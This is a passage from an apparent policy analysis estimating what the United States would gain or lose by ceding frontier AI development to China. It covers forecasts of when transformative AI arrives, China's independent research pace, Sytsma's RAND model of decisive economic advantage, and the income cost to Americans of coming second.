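The American lead at the decisive stage would depend on what the United States does about these leaks. In the first of Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028, the United States ends distillation, tightens chip controls and extends them to offshore data centers. These measures secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, so China has nothing comparable to the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. In the second scenario, Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up the difference by deploying them faster, and it sells cheap, good-enough systems to much of the world.

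Anthropic sells models that compete with Chinese ones and has long lobbied for chip controls, so it has an interest in making the first scenario look attainable and the second alarming. But American models are still more capable in both scenarios, so even Anthropic's bad case for 2028 has a high q, though the lead is thin.

The United States probably becomes less likely to still lead the longer transformative AI takes. Alexander expects China to compete seriously on compute from about 2035. After that, he thinks China will most likely have a large advantage because of its factories, its energy supply and chip prices that don't include Nvidia's profit margins. If he is right, q depends heavily on when transformative AI arrives.

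### When the decisive stage might come

Forecasts shortened sharply in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a forecast by the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. The term means roughly that a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Less than three months earlier, the most bullish of them gave only a 50% chance that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

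Their main evidence was METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up. Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive. A straight-line extrapolation of recent progress gives a date by the end of 2027, and an extrapolation of how much staff say AI helps them gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027.

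These forecasts deserve considerable weight but not complete trust. The methods rely on the same few observations from one company, and under the forecasters' earlier model, a speed-up this large by November had less than a 4% chance. Naam's comparison with real work suggests later dates. If horizons for real work were 33 to 41 times shorter than the benchmarks suggest but doubled at the same rate, they would reach any given level about a year and a half later. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than that rate between June and October, which would make the delay longer.

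To turn this into a value for q, suppose for illustration that the United States has a 90% chance of leading if transformative AI arrives before 2030, 70% if it arrives between 2030 and 2035, and 40% if it arrives later. The 90% leaves room for a Chinese breakthrough and for a crisis over Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made, although Stewart reports that such disruptions would hit China harder than the United States. Three illustrative views of the timing then give:

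| View of timing | Before 2030 | 2030–2035 | After 2035 | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 85% | 10% | 5% | 0.86 |
| Middle | 60% | 25% | 15% | 0.78 |
| Slow | 20% | 30% | 50% | 0.59 |

The worked example's q of 0.8 fits the middle view. Someone who expects transformative AI only in the late 2030s should use a much lower q. On that view, the United States would lose less by ceding, because it may well not be leading by then.

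Theft could lower every figure in the last column. Lifland and colleagues think that if American companies train a superhuman researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal its training recipe and maybe the model itself. The result would be closer to a tie than to a Chinese lead, and the equation doesn't account for ties. How much that matters depends on whether a short lead would have been worth anything, which is a question about d.

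### Is Beijing racing to AGI?

All this assumes that China would carry on if the United States stopped. Chinese companies almost certainly would, but it is much less clear that the Chinese government wants what American companies are trying to build.

Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten in 2025, argues that Beijing does not expect superintelligence soon. Based mostly on conversations with people who follow the subject, he says its strategy is to "fast follow". It would accept being one or two years behind on models, spend a decade catching up in chips, and win by putting AI into factories, robots and weapons sooner than America does. A government that expected superintelligence soon would hardly accept a two-year gap. He names one notable exception to this outlook in China, Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, but DeepSeek has far less money than the big American companies and could not pay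 to build on a similar scale without the state.

China's spending fits his account. Anthropic, which describes the Communist Party as highly motivated to lead in AI, says Beijing has put tens of billions of dollars into its AI and chip sectors, while American companies spend hundreds of billions on data centers. Beijing's "AI+" policy is also mainly about adoption, especially in robots and other physical machines. A state racing to build AGI would presumably spend more of its money on giant training runs, though the chip controls limit how much it could usefully spend.

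This evidence is quickly becoming outdated, however. Alexander wrote before Mythos Preview showed how well a frontier model could attack other people's software. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who compared the model to a "fully automatic Gatling gun" facing people still sharpening their swords. Governments can change their minds within months of a shock like that, and Beijing could order a national effort without announcing it.

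If the United States left the race, China's fast-follow strategy might slow its progress, since a government content to follow might feel less urgency without a leader, and a plan built on copying doesn't work at the frontier. But China could also take first place just by continuing its work. Chinese companies would probably keep going at whatever pace their chips and ideas allow, with the state stepping in if they find something of obvious military value. This favors a longer delay than the public gap suggests, but it isn't safe to assume that China would stop.

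### How much of China's progress is its own

What Chinese companies gain from American ones comes through several channels, and a withdrawal would not close them all.

American ideas reach China through published papers, employees who change jobs, and theft. Alexander thinks most advances in one country quickly spread to the other. If American frontier research stopped, China would no longer get new ideas from it, although years of existing papers would remain.

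The second channel is model outputs. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs have opened thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models, and an article in a Chinese state-owned outlet called the practice a "back door" that the country's labs depend on. A former ByteDance researcher said it saves them from building their own data pipelines. Chinese labs also use American models as research assistants. If the United States withdrew, they could keep copying the last American models until they caught up, but would then have nothing better to copy.

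Chips would keep flowing to China, because Nvidia would still want to sell them. If smuggling cuts the American advantage in new computing power from 31-fold to 10-fold, smuggled chips make up about two-thirds of the computing power China adds.

Competitive pressure is the hardest factor to measure. Every American release shows Chinese companies what is possible and gives them a target. It also gives their investors a reason to fund the work.

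There is no agreed estimate of how much of China's progress comes from these spillovers and how much from its own research, but two rough calculations suggest the size of each. The first starts from compute. If a tenfold compute disadvantage should put China 12 to 24 months behind, and the measured gap is 3 to 8 months, then something is making up 4 to 21 months. Copying and uncounted foreign chips are more likely explanations than better Chinese algorithms, since Alexander finds no sign that Chinese models use compute more efficiently than American ones.

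The second uses Anthropic's scenarios. Suppose Chinese models were four months behind in May 2026 and would be 12 to 24 months behind at the end of 2028 if Washington closed the leaks. China would then fall another 8 to 20 months behind over about 31 months, so on its own it would progress at between a third and three-quarters of the American pace. This probably exaggerates the effect of a withdrawal, because Anthropic's scenario assumes that China is also cut off from the chips, and Anthropic is arguing that the leaks are important.

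Better evidence may come soon. If American companies manage to block distillation and the gap on private tests then widens, how fast it widens will show how much distillation was helping Chinese labs.

### Where the talent, chips and money would go

A withdrawal would also free up American resources, some of which could speed up China's progress. This is mostly guesswork, since there is no close precedent.

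Top researchers tend to go where the frontier is. Companies value them highly, and Alexander mentions offers of up to $1 billion for a single person. Some Chinese-born researchers in America would probably return to China. Most of the others would have strong personal and legal reasons not to work there, and would more likely move into applied AI or to labs in Europe, Canada or the Gulf. If enough of them regrouped in London or Paris with American money, China might not take the lead.

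Existing American data centers would stay where they are and keep running existing models for customers. Where new chips went would depend on US export policy. Nvidia already lobbies to sell advanced chips to China, and it could argue for this more easily if the United States had given up the race that export controls were meant to win. If the government ceded the race and also dropped the controls, it would undo most of the delay it had achieved. Investors would probably move much of their capital from developing AI to running and selling it, unless they found frontier labs abroad that they were allowed to fund.

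### A low, a middle and a high delay

These pieces fit into a simple model. Let T be the number of months American companies would need to reach transformative AI if they carried on. If they stop today, China first needs L months to catch up with the point they had reached, at the pace it manages now, because there is still something to copy. From there it has to find its own way at a pace p, where 1 is the American pace. China's own research determines p, together with any boost from American chips, people and money. It arrives after L + T/p months, so

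Delay = L + T/p − T

For illustration, let T be 24 months, which puts American transformative AI at the end of 2028:

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months to catch up (L) | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| Share of Chinese progress from its own research | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| Boost from American chips, people and money | × 1.25 | × 1.33 | none |
| Pace after catching up (p) | 1 | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| China reaches transformative AI | March 2029 | mid-2030 | end of 2032 |
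| Delay | 3 months | 18 months | 4 years |

The low case assumes that the public gap is the true gap and that American resources make up for everything China loses. This is roughly what people assume when they say that China would build transformative AI anyway. The high case adds a large hidden lead and strict chip controls. The middle case seems the most reasonable, and its estimate of 18 months is the midpoint of the one to two years that China should lag because of compute alone.

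The delay runs from the date when the first country would have had transformative AI. China's own delay would be shorter, because it would have come second anyway. It would be zero in the low case, one year in the middle case and three years in the high case.

The result also depends on T. If American companies were only 12 months away, the middle delay would be 12 months. If they were ten years away, the formula gives five and a half years, but by then China might have plenty of its own chips, and a pace estimated from today's shortage would be badly out of date. A constant p is also too simple if AI speeds up AI research. Once Chinese models matched today's best American AI research assistants, their developers would get some of the same acceleration. Until then, they could keep renting the old American models.

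A longer delay postpones whatever good AI would do, and might leave more time to make it safe. It also makes a reversible halt less risky. In the middle case, three and a half years pass between the American exit and Chinese transformative AI, and for the first six months China is still behind the models American companies already have. An American government that had kept its chips and research teams together would have a fair amount of time to notice China pulling ahead, provided that Chinese companies kept releasing their best models or American intelligence could see the unreleased ones.

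## Whether an AI lead becomes lasting economic dominance

If China built transformative AI first, the harm to Americans would depend a lot on whether the United States could catch up. In the worked example, a Chinese lead has a 30% chance (d = 0.3) of becoming decisive, either economically or militarily. China could achieve economic dominance without threats or fighting if its economy grew so much faster than everyone else's that other countries could never close the gap.

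### How a bigger economy could pull away

In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies grow at the same steady rate, the larger one stays ahead by the same ratio. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), which its author Tom Davidson calls speculative, examines what would happen if growth kept speeding up. Today an economy can turn its output into more workers only slowly, by raising children. If AI and robots could do all the work, an economy could use its output to build more of them, which would increase output and allow it to build still more. Davidson notes that most economists don't expect AGI to accelerate growth much.

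He illustrates the idea with a hyperbolic equation:

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Y0 is output at the start, t is the number of years, and k sets how strongly size raises growth. At any moment the economy grows at a rate of k times its current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. Take two imaginary countries that start with outputs of 30 and 20, and let k be 0.001, so that they begin by growing at 3% and 2% a year:

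| Year | Larger country | Smaller country | Larger country's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 10 | 43 | 25 | 63% |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 69% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 98% |

Little changes for 20 years, and then the larger country pulls far ahead of the smaller one. The formula gives an infinite output a few months after year 33, so some physical limit would have to slow growth before then. But the larger country could already be dominant by the time that happens.

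If a country's lead in years stays the same, faster growth widens the gap in output. At 3% growth, an economy that is 50% larger is about 14 years ahead. If it stays 14 years ahead and both economies later double every two years, the gap grows to seven doublings, or 128-fold. A one-year lead means a twofold gap if output doubles once a year, and a 4,096-fold gap if it doubles every month. Davidson expects physical capital to double about once a year soon after AGI, though he thinks much faster doubling is possible later.

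### Trade, self-sufficiency and copying

Davidson then raises four objections to his own argument. One is that countries trade, so the relevant economies are trading blocs. If the United States, with about a quarter of world output, stopped trading with other countries, the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest.

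A leader that stopped trading would also need things that only other countries make. Essential steps in chipmaking take place in many countries, and an America without trade would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building chipmaking machines. Davidson thinks a leader could withstand this loss. Suppose a sudden break cut every country's output to a third. A leader with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and at very high growth rates it would soon recover. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw to get better terms.

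He finds copying, or diffusion, the most convincing objection to lasting dominance. The leader has to discover new technology, while followers only have to copy it. Japan and China both grew faster than the United States for decades this way. OpenAI made its o1 reasoning model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance rose with computing power. A leader that wanted to prevent copying would have to forbid its companies from making profitable sales abroad, because the buyer's country learns something from each sale.

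Diffusion might be too slow to help followers who rely on human engineers if the leader's AI does research at many times human speed, because each product would be obsolete by the time they understood it. But the followers would have AI too, perhaps bought from the leader, and it should speed up their copying. The outcome depends on how much worse the followers' AI is and whether the leader's companies compete to sell them their best AI.

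The fourth objection is that forming a bloc sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone invited into the first bloc might foresee this and refuse to join. Davidson doesn't think this would stop a single country, whose government can prevent part of it from breaking away, or a bloc with a strong common ideology.

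He concludes that a country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had over half of world output, accepted lower output for a while, and made a concerted effort to block diffusion. He is unsure whether any leader would manage such an effort. A leader that got far ahead might make its position permanent by claiming the solar system's resources, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth.

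### Could China reach half of world output?

China is far from producing half of the world's output. IMF projections reported in Kovalenko's *World's largest economies in 2026 ranked by GDP* put world output in 2026 at $123.6 trillion at market exchange rates, with $31.8 trillion from the United States and $20.7 trillion, or about 17%, from China. At purchasing power parity, which corrects for lower prices in China, Statistics Times' *Projected World GDP Ranking* (2026) puts China $11.7 trillion ahead of the United States. Purchasing power parity is probably the better guide to how many factories and robots a country can build at home, and market exchange rates to what it can buy abroad.

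China produces 17% of world output at market prices, so its output would have to grow fivefold relative to everyone else's to reach half. Davidson cites Britain as a precedent, because its share of world output rose eightfold around the Industrial Revolution. A similar rise would take China to roughly two-thirds. But Britain's share rose from only 1% to 8%, between 1500 and 1900, which is weak evidence that a country can go from 17% to 50% in a decade or two.

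China produces 17% of world output. If its output grew by 10% a year relative to everyone else's, it would reach half of world output in about 17 years. At 30% a year, it would take six. Most published estimates of AI's effect are much lower. In a RAND growth model, embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. With that advantage, China would need more than 40 years to reach half. CADE's *New US report links artificial intelligence to renewed economic divergence* summarizes a report by the White House's economic advisers, who reviewed estimates that AI could raise output by anything from a few percent to more than 40% over ten years. If China gained 40% and nobody else gained anything, its share would rise to 22%.

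China therefore reaches half of world output only if growth accelerates roughly as Davidson describes. The United States, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia together produce about half of world output, so China could not easily organize a larger bloc against them. But if the United States had ceded the AI race, that group would not have the best AI.

China might be better than the United States at keeping an AI lead from spreading. Davidson expects an American lead to spread because most of the world's factories and workers are elsewhere, so American AI companies would earn the most by helping, say, German manufacturers build robots in Germany. China has far more factories than the United States and could keep more of that work at home. Beijing can also give its companies orders, but so can Washington. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* recounts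 that the US government ordered Anthropic in 2026 to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, and within hours the company turned them off for every customer. The episode suggests that a state can block access to a model quickly but may hurt its own economy by doing it. Blocking the export of robots would be harder, since anyone who buys one can take it apart.

### Sytsma's model of a lead that feeds itself

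Tobias Sytsma of RAND starts from how an AI lead might reinforce itself, rather than from the size of an economy, as Davidson does. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) defines such an advantage as a regime in which an early lead keeps widening until no policy open to the follower can restore the balance in time. The definition concerns the economic capacity to dominate, not the intention to use it.

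The model follows four gaps between a leader and a follower: in the quality of their technology (Δx), in how widely they deploy AI (Δz), in hardware (Δh) and in ordinary capital such as buildings and machines (Δκ). Each gap is a logarithm, so 0.1 means a lead of about 10% and 0.69 means a twofold lead. Capital gets a weight of 0.3 in the income gap:

Δy = 0.3Δκ + 0.7(Δx + Δz)

The leader begins with a temporary head start. When that ends, and as long as hardware is plentiful, two equations determine what happens to the technology and deployment gaps:

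Yearly change in Δx = λ_x·Δx + β·Δz

Yearly change in Δz = ρ·Δx + λ_z·Δz

Normally λ_x is negative, because the follower copies the leader's technology and the gap shrinks. λ_z is negative because the leader runs out of places to deploy AI and the follower catches up. The other two terms widen the gaps. β measures how much a country improves its technology by deploying it, and ρ measures how strongly better technology increases deployment. If β is 0.2, a 10% lead in deployment adds about 2% a year to the lead in technology.

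If λ_x is negative, the gaps grow without limit when

βρ > λ_x·λ_z

Suppose λ_x is −0.15 and λ_z is −0.20, so their product is 0.03. If β and ρ are both 0.2, their product is 0.04, which is above 0.03, and the lead widens. If both are 0.15, their product is 0.0225, which is below 0.03, and the lead fades. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel. It requires only that experience with AI accumulate faster than knowledge spreads, not that AI improve itself.

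But crossing the line may not matter much in practice. With β and ρ at 0.2, the equations imply that the gaps eventually double about every 26 years, turning a 10% lead into a 20% lead. With both at 0.15, the gaps halve about every 30 years. The two cases would be hard to tell apart within a decade. Sytsma's illustration of a strong flywheel sets both at 0.9, and with decay rates of −0.20 the gaps would double every year until hardware ran short.

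Ceding the race could itself turn a temporary Chinese lead into a growing one, because the model assumes that the follower is trying to catch up. If a halt kept American companies from using what they learned about Chinese AI to build their own models, λ_x might weaken from −0.15 to, say, −0.05. The threshold would then fall from 0.03 to 0.01, and a lead that would have faded at β = ρ = 0.15 would grow. Being free to buy Chinese systems would offset some of this.

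Hardware opens another route to dominance. A shortage of chips at first holds the leader back, because it can't deploy as much AI as it would like. But if it spends its extra income on chips, it can deploy more, learn more, earn more and buy more chips again. With μ for how strongly extra income raises hardware investment and λ_h for how fast a hardware lead fades, and with capital that adjusts quickly, the lead grows if

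βμ > λ_x(λ_h + μ)

With λ_x still at −0.15 and λ_h at −0.20, whether the lead grows depends on μ and β. At Sytsma's highest value for μ, 0.1, which represents a wartime-scale effort of about 10% of GDP, the lead grows if β is above 0.15. If μ is 0.03, β has to be above 0.85. At his lowest value, 0.003, which is close to what the world now spends on cloud infrastructure, β would have to be nearly 10, and he considers no value above 1. So China could use this route only by spending vastly more on chips than the tens of billions of dollars Beijing has put in so far.

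### What the simulations found

Nobody has measured β or ρ for AGI, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times over 20 simulated years, drawing most inputs at random from wide ranges. He varied the length of the head start and whether capital moves quickly or slowly toward the more productive economy. He counted how often the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's. At that ratio, a leader that put a tenth of its income into hardware would spend ten times the follower's entire output on it each year.

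| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% |

About a fifth of the runs returned toward parity, however long the head start. Most of the rest reached the 100-fold gap, but in others the lead grew so slowly that the leader was on average only about 30% richer after 20 years. A longer head start made extreme dominance more common.

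These percentages depend heavily on λ_x, which was positive in 96% of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap. A positive λ_x means that better AI speeds up AI research enough to outweigh copying by the follower, which Sytsma likens to an intelligence explosion. He drew λ_x evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five-eighths of the runs had a self-reinforcing technology lead built in. The top of the range comes from estimates that automating AI research could make software progress three to six times as fast. To convert these estimates into a value for λ_x, he assumed that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader.

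His counts can be roughly separated by the sign of λ_x. About 2,500 runs should have had a positive λ_x, and 1,942 of them, or 78%, reached a 100-fold gap. About 1,500 should have had a negative λ_x, and only 82 of them, or a little over 5%, reached that gap. Hardware reinvestment drove 80 of the 82, and the development flywheel drove the other two. In the model, economic dominance is therefore likely if there is an intelligence explosion that one country can keep to itself, and unlikely otherwise.

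Dominance also takes years to develop, longer than talk of winning the race suggests. Sytsma's article for general readers, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median of about 10 years to reach a 100-fold gap if the technology is self-reinforcing, and 14.5 years if it is not. The fastest cases took about three years.

### What a follower could do about it

Sytsma also tested what the follower could achieve by responding once the leader was five times as rich. His "full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to chips and slows its research and construction. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. He tried each at three strengths and counted how often it prevented the 100-fold gap:

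| Response at a fivefold gap | Self-reinforcing technology | No self-reinforcing technology |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Containment, weak | 0.3% | 10% |
| Containment, medium | 0.6% | 15% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19% |

The right-hand column covers only about 80 runs, so its figures are rough. Against self-reinforcing technology, strong denial worked about a quarter of the time if the follower acted early. When denial failed against such technology, even the strong version delayed the 100-fold gap by little more than a year. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this well for self-reinforcing technology but less well for other technology. In that case, strong denial worked almost equally well over a range of early starting points, and moving from weak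 to strong denial tripled the success rate.

The United States could cede frontier development and still practice denial without waiting for a fivefold gap, since export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment do much of what Sytsma describes. Keeping the controls would therefore reduce d and lengthen the delay before China got transformative AI. If the government dropped them along with the race, it would lose its best tool for preventing Chinese dominance. The controls will become less effective anyway as China learns to make better chips.

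### What the model leaves out

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers completely and that each country makes a single product. The model has only two blocs, so the follower has no allies and can't buy from a third country. It leaves out trade in goods and AI services, though Davidson suggests that trade is one of the main ways for followers to keep up. It also keeps the strength of copying the same however large the gap becomes. Sytsma mentions that if copying intensified as the gap grew, the lead would level off at a very large but finite size.

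He also assumes that nobody loses control of AI, even in the runs where AI rapidly improves AI. Those runs produce dominance most often and most quickly.

*Decisive Economic Advantage* points out that China could gain an advantage even without frontier models, because it has a record of building infrastructure and putting technology to use at scale. In *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), a simulation of the two economies, the United States is ahead while AI assists human workers, with China catching up once AI agents produce on their own. The number of Chinese agents grows quickly in the simulation, which is doubtful while China is short of chips. But staying in the race to build the best models would not protect the United States from losing a contest over deployment.

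### Why a lead might fade

Past technological leads did not last. Britain tried and failed to keep its industrial machinery to itself, and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors. In both cases, Sytsma says, rivals copied the technology and the leader's further improvements brought smaller returns.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, give reasons to expect the same with AI. They think AI will transform society and that its capabilities will keep improving quickly. But they expect the transformation to go only as fast as people and organizations change, and they expect highly capable models to stay widely available. AI may find new drugs faster, for example, but companies still have to run clinical trials that take years. If they are right, a country that got a better model six months earlier would spend most of that time waiting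 for its own hospitals and regulators.

In Sytsma's terms, they expect a low ρ, because better technology doesn't quickly lead to wider use, and a strongly negative λ_x, because others soon have similar models. They also doubt that AI research is close to sustaining itself. When they had frontier AI agents do open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. This is useful evidence against fully automated research. But AI can speed up research without being able to write a good paper alone, and METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before suggests that it already does. The speed-up may not stay inside one country, though, and so far it hasn't widened the public gap between American and Chinese models.

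History isn't entirely reassuring, either. Anthropic (2025) notes that electrification and the internal combustion engine came with a large divergence in living standards around the world. Countries that could adopt the new technology narrowed the gap with the leaders, while those that couldn't fell far behind. The United States would surely be among the adopters. In Anthropic's usage data, people in Singapore, which has no leading AI developer, used its Claude models 4.6 times as much as expected from the country's population. A rich country can evidently use AI without building it, as long as someone will sell it access.

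### A rough value for the economic part of d

An illustrative estimate can combine Sytsma's results with an assumed probability that a technology lead reinforces itself between countries. The table applies the 78% and 5% from his runs, then halves the result as a rough guess to allow for trade, allies and slow institutions.

| Chance of a self-reinforcing technology lead | Chance of a 100-fold gap in the model | After halving |
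|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13% | 6% |
| 30% | 27% | 14% |
| 62.5% (Sytsma's range) | 51% | 25% |

The middle row seems a reasonable starting point. It accounts for a little under half of the worked example's d of 0.3, and the rest would have to come from military dominance. Someone who expects a Chinese government to block diffusion successfully should use a higher estimate, and someone who expects AI to spread as electricity did should use a lower one. The 100-fold threshold may be too strict, because a much smaller gap could also be decisive if China used it well.

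### Could the United States re-enter the race?

The United States could reverse a decision to cede, which would make China's lead less likely to become decisive. In the simple model of delay, American companies that restarted would finish later by the length of their pause. If ceding postpones transformative AI by a given number of months, the United States therefore has that long to restart and still finish no later than China. In the three illustrative cases, this deadline comes after 3 months, 18 months and 4 years. At the 18-month deadline in the middle case, China would be ahead of the point where American companies stopped by about eight months of progress at those companies' earlier pace.

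These deadlines assume that American companies can resume at full speed immediately. If they needed six months to rehire researchers and reconnect their data centers, the middle deadline would come after a year and the low one would have passed before they stopped. Copying would give them more time. If learning from Chinese models saved them a quarter of the remaining 24 months, they would gain six months.

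Chips would be less of an obstacle than people, at least for a few years, because the United States starts with most of the world's AI computing power. The range of decay rates that Sytsma uses implies that a hardware gap measured in logarithms would halve in roughly two to seven years without new investment. The advantage would shrink more slowly if the US government kept buying chips to run existing models. Researchers would be harder to retain. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* reports that the United States attracts the world's most talented researchers, but China trains close to half of those in the top tier. Many of them might have gone home or into other work by the time Washington wanted them back.

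If technology spreads as it has in the past, the United States could re-enter the race after the deadline and still become a serious competitor. With λ_x at −0.15 and weak feedback from deployment, a technology gap halves in under five years. If technology is self-reinforcing, the United States would be restarting its research while China's lead was still growing, and followers in Sytsma's analysis rarely recovered from that position.

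Restarting would also be politically hard. A government that had stopped because it feared losing control of AI would see the strongest reason to restart when Chinese AI began improving very quickly, but that rapid improvement would also make the technology look more dangerous than it had when the government stopped.

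## What Americans would lose in income by coming second

If China leads but never dominates, the United States becomes a rich country that buys Chinese technology. In the worked example, that outcome has a value (b_N) of 0.95. Americans would lose income in three ways. They would get new AI later than American companies would have supplied it, Chinese firms would collect the profits from inventing it, and those firms or their government could charge Americans more or refuse to sell to them.

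### What a delay costs

Suppose the leader's income grows at a rate g, and the follower is always where the leader was L years earlier. The follower's income is then e^(−gL) times the leader's, where e is about 2.718. While the lag lasts, it costs the follower

Share of income lost = 1 − e^(−gL)

Turning this into dollars requires a figure for US output, which ran at an annual rate of $32.5 trillion in the second quarter of 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment*. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that output before adjusting for inflation grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter, bringing it to about $33 trillion.

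| Growth (g) | Lag (L) | Share of income lost | Yearly loss at today's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 year | 1% | $0.3 trillion |
| 6% | 1 year | 6% | $1.9 trillion |
| 6% | 3 years | 16% | $5.4 trillion |
| 30% | 1 year | 26% | $8.6 trillion |
| 30% | 3 years | 59% | $19.6 trillion |

If the United States ceded the race, Americans would still get the roughly 2% annual growth that comes from everything other than AI, so g should include only the growth that AI adds.

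L includes both the delay before China builds transformative AI, which is 18 months in the middle case, and the wait for Chinese firms to sell it to Americans. If that wait lasts another six months, L is two years. American hospitals and factories would need time to adopt AI under either policy, so adoption adds to L only if Chinese systems are harder to adopt.

In 2022 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that the United States could miss out on trillions of dollars of growth if it failed to confront China's technological challenge. Axios' *Losing tech race with China could cost U.S. trillions* describes the scenario behind the warning, in which China controls the world's digital infrastructure, dominates its technology platforms and the production of critical hardware, and uses biotechnology and new energy to transform its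 economy. The United States would lose several industries at once, so the figure is little help in estimating the loss from AI alone, and Axios reports no time period or calculation for it. The claim is also smaller than it sounds, because losing even 1% of GDP every year for ten years would cost $3.3 trillion at the economy's present size.

### How much growth is at stake

A simulation from RAND gives some idea of how large g could be. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compares two versions of a single advanced economy between 2025 and 2045. In "Tool World", AI only helps people do their work and research. In "Agent World", AI agents can also replace them, so output depends on the number of agents:

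Output = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65

Here K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, where ω is between 1 and 10. N grows with the stock of computing hardware, whose price falls 15% a year until it reaches a floor. In Tool World, N is zero.

Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain inputs at random from wide ranges. Growth averaged 5.8% a year with agents and 2.0% with tools, and by 2045 the economy with agents was on average about 3.6 times as large. Some extreme runs raised these averages, and the median growth rate with agents was 4.6%. In about 2% of the runs, the agents were so few or so inefficient that the economy with tools grew slightly faster.

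The 3.6-fold difference is the cost of never using agents, not of ceding the race, since a country that ceded could still buy or rent them. Sytsma's model also leaves out rivals, trade and copying. The growth rate is more useful here. Agents add about 4 percentage points a year to growth, and at that rate a two-year lag would cost about 8% of income, or $2.5 trillion a year in today's economy.

Sytsma also estimates that if agents could begin multiplying a year sooner, the median gain through 2045 would be worth 60% of one year's GDP today, using a discount rate of 8%. The gain is 20% at the 5th percentile and 380% at the 95th. These figures overstate AI's contribution, because the method moves the whole path of output forward by a year, including ordinary growth. For an economy growing at 2% without AI, the same method would give a gain of roughly 20%. Subtracting that from the median leaves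 about 40% of GDP, or $13 trillion, for each year of delay. An 18-month delay would then cost about $20 trillion in total over the two decades.

The results depended most on how many agents a given amount of computing power can support and how much the country invests in computing hardware. This dependence on hardware would help a country that ceded the race but kept its data centers. The United States has received about seven times as much AI computing power as China since 2022. Even if older software halved the number of agents each American chip could support, the United States could run about three and a half times as many as China. But this advantage would last only as long as Americans kept buying chips, and extra copies of an old model wouldn't help with a task that the model can't do.

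### A longer lag in poorer countries

A 2026 model of delayed adoption in poorer countries combines a long lag with fast growth. It treats an economy as a collection of tasks, each done by people or machines. In rich countries, the share done by machines rises along an S-shaped curve and reaches 100% after 15 years. The economy then grows by 18% a year. Poorer countries follow the same curve ten years later. After 25 years, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the lag.

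The delay formula gives the same answer. If ordinary growth is 2%, AI adds 16 points at full automation, and a ten-year delay would reduce income by 1 − e^(−1.6), or 80%. Each year cut from the lag is worth $42.6 trillion in today's money to the 5.4 billion people in low- and middle-income countries outside China.

The same arithmetic applies to the United States, but most of the reasons for a ten-year lag do not. Poor countries adopt machines slowly because wages are low, borrowing is expensive, electricity is unreliable and much of the work is physical. America has high wages, cheap capital and a lot of office work. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, 2026) combined scores of each occupation's exposure to frontier AI with employment data from 141 countries, and found that high-income countries were substantially more exposed than low-income ones. Americans would therefore have more to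 gain from each new Chinese system than people in poorer countries, and more to lose if they couldn't get it.

A country that imports its AI may never quite catch up with the frontier while it keeps moving. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) makes this point in an extension to its growth model, where firms without domestic AI use foreign models over the internet and the country's technology converges on the world frontier at a limited speed. For a rich country with good internet connections, that speed would depend mostly on what the supplier is willing to sell.

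### The inventor's profits

Users of an invention usually gain far more from it than the inventor does. NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?* summarizes an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that American innovators since the Second World War have kept about 2.2% of the total value of their innovations. They keep about 7% at first, but that share shrinks as their advantage wears off. The estimate counts only profits above a normal return on investment. That is the right measure here because Americans who stopped investing in frontier AI could earn a normal return elsewhere.

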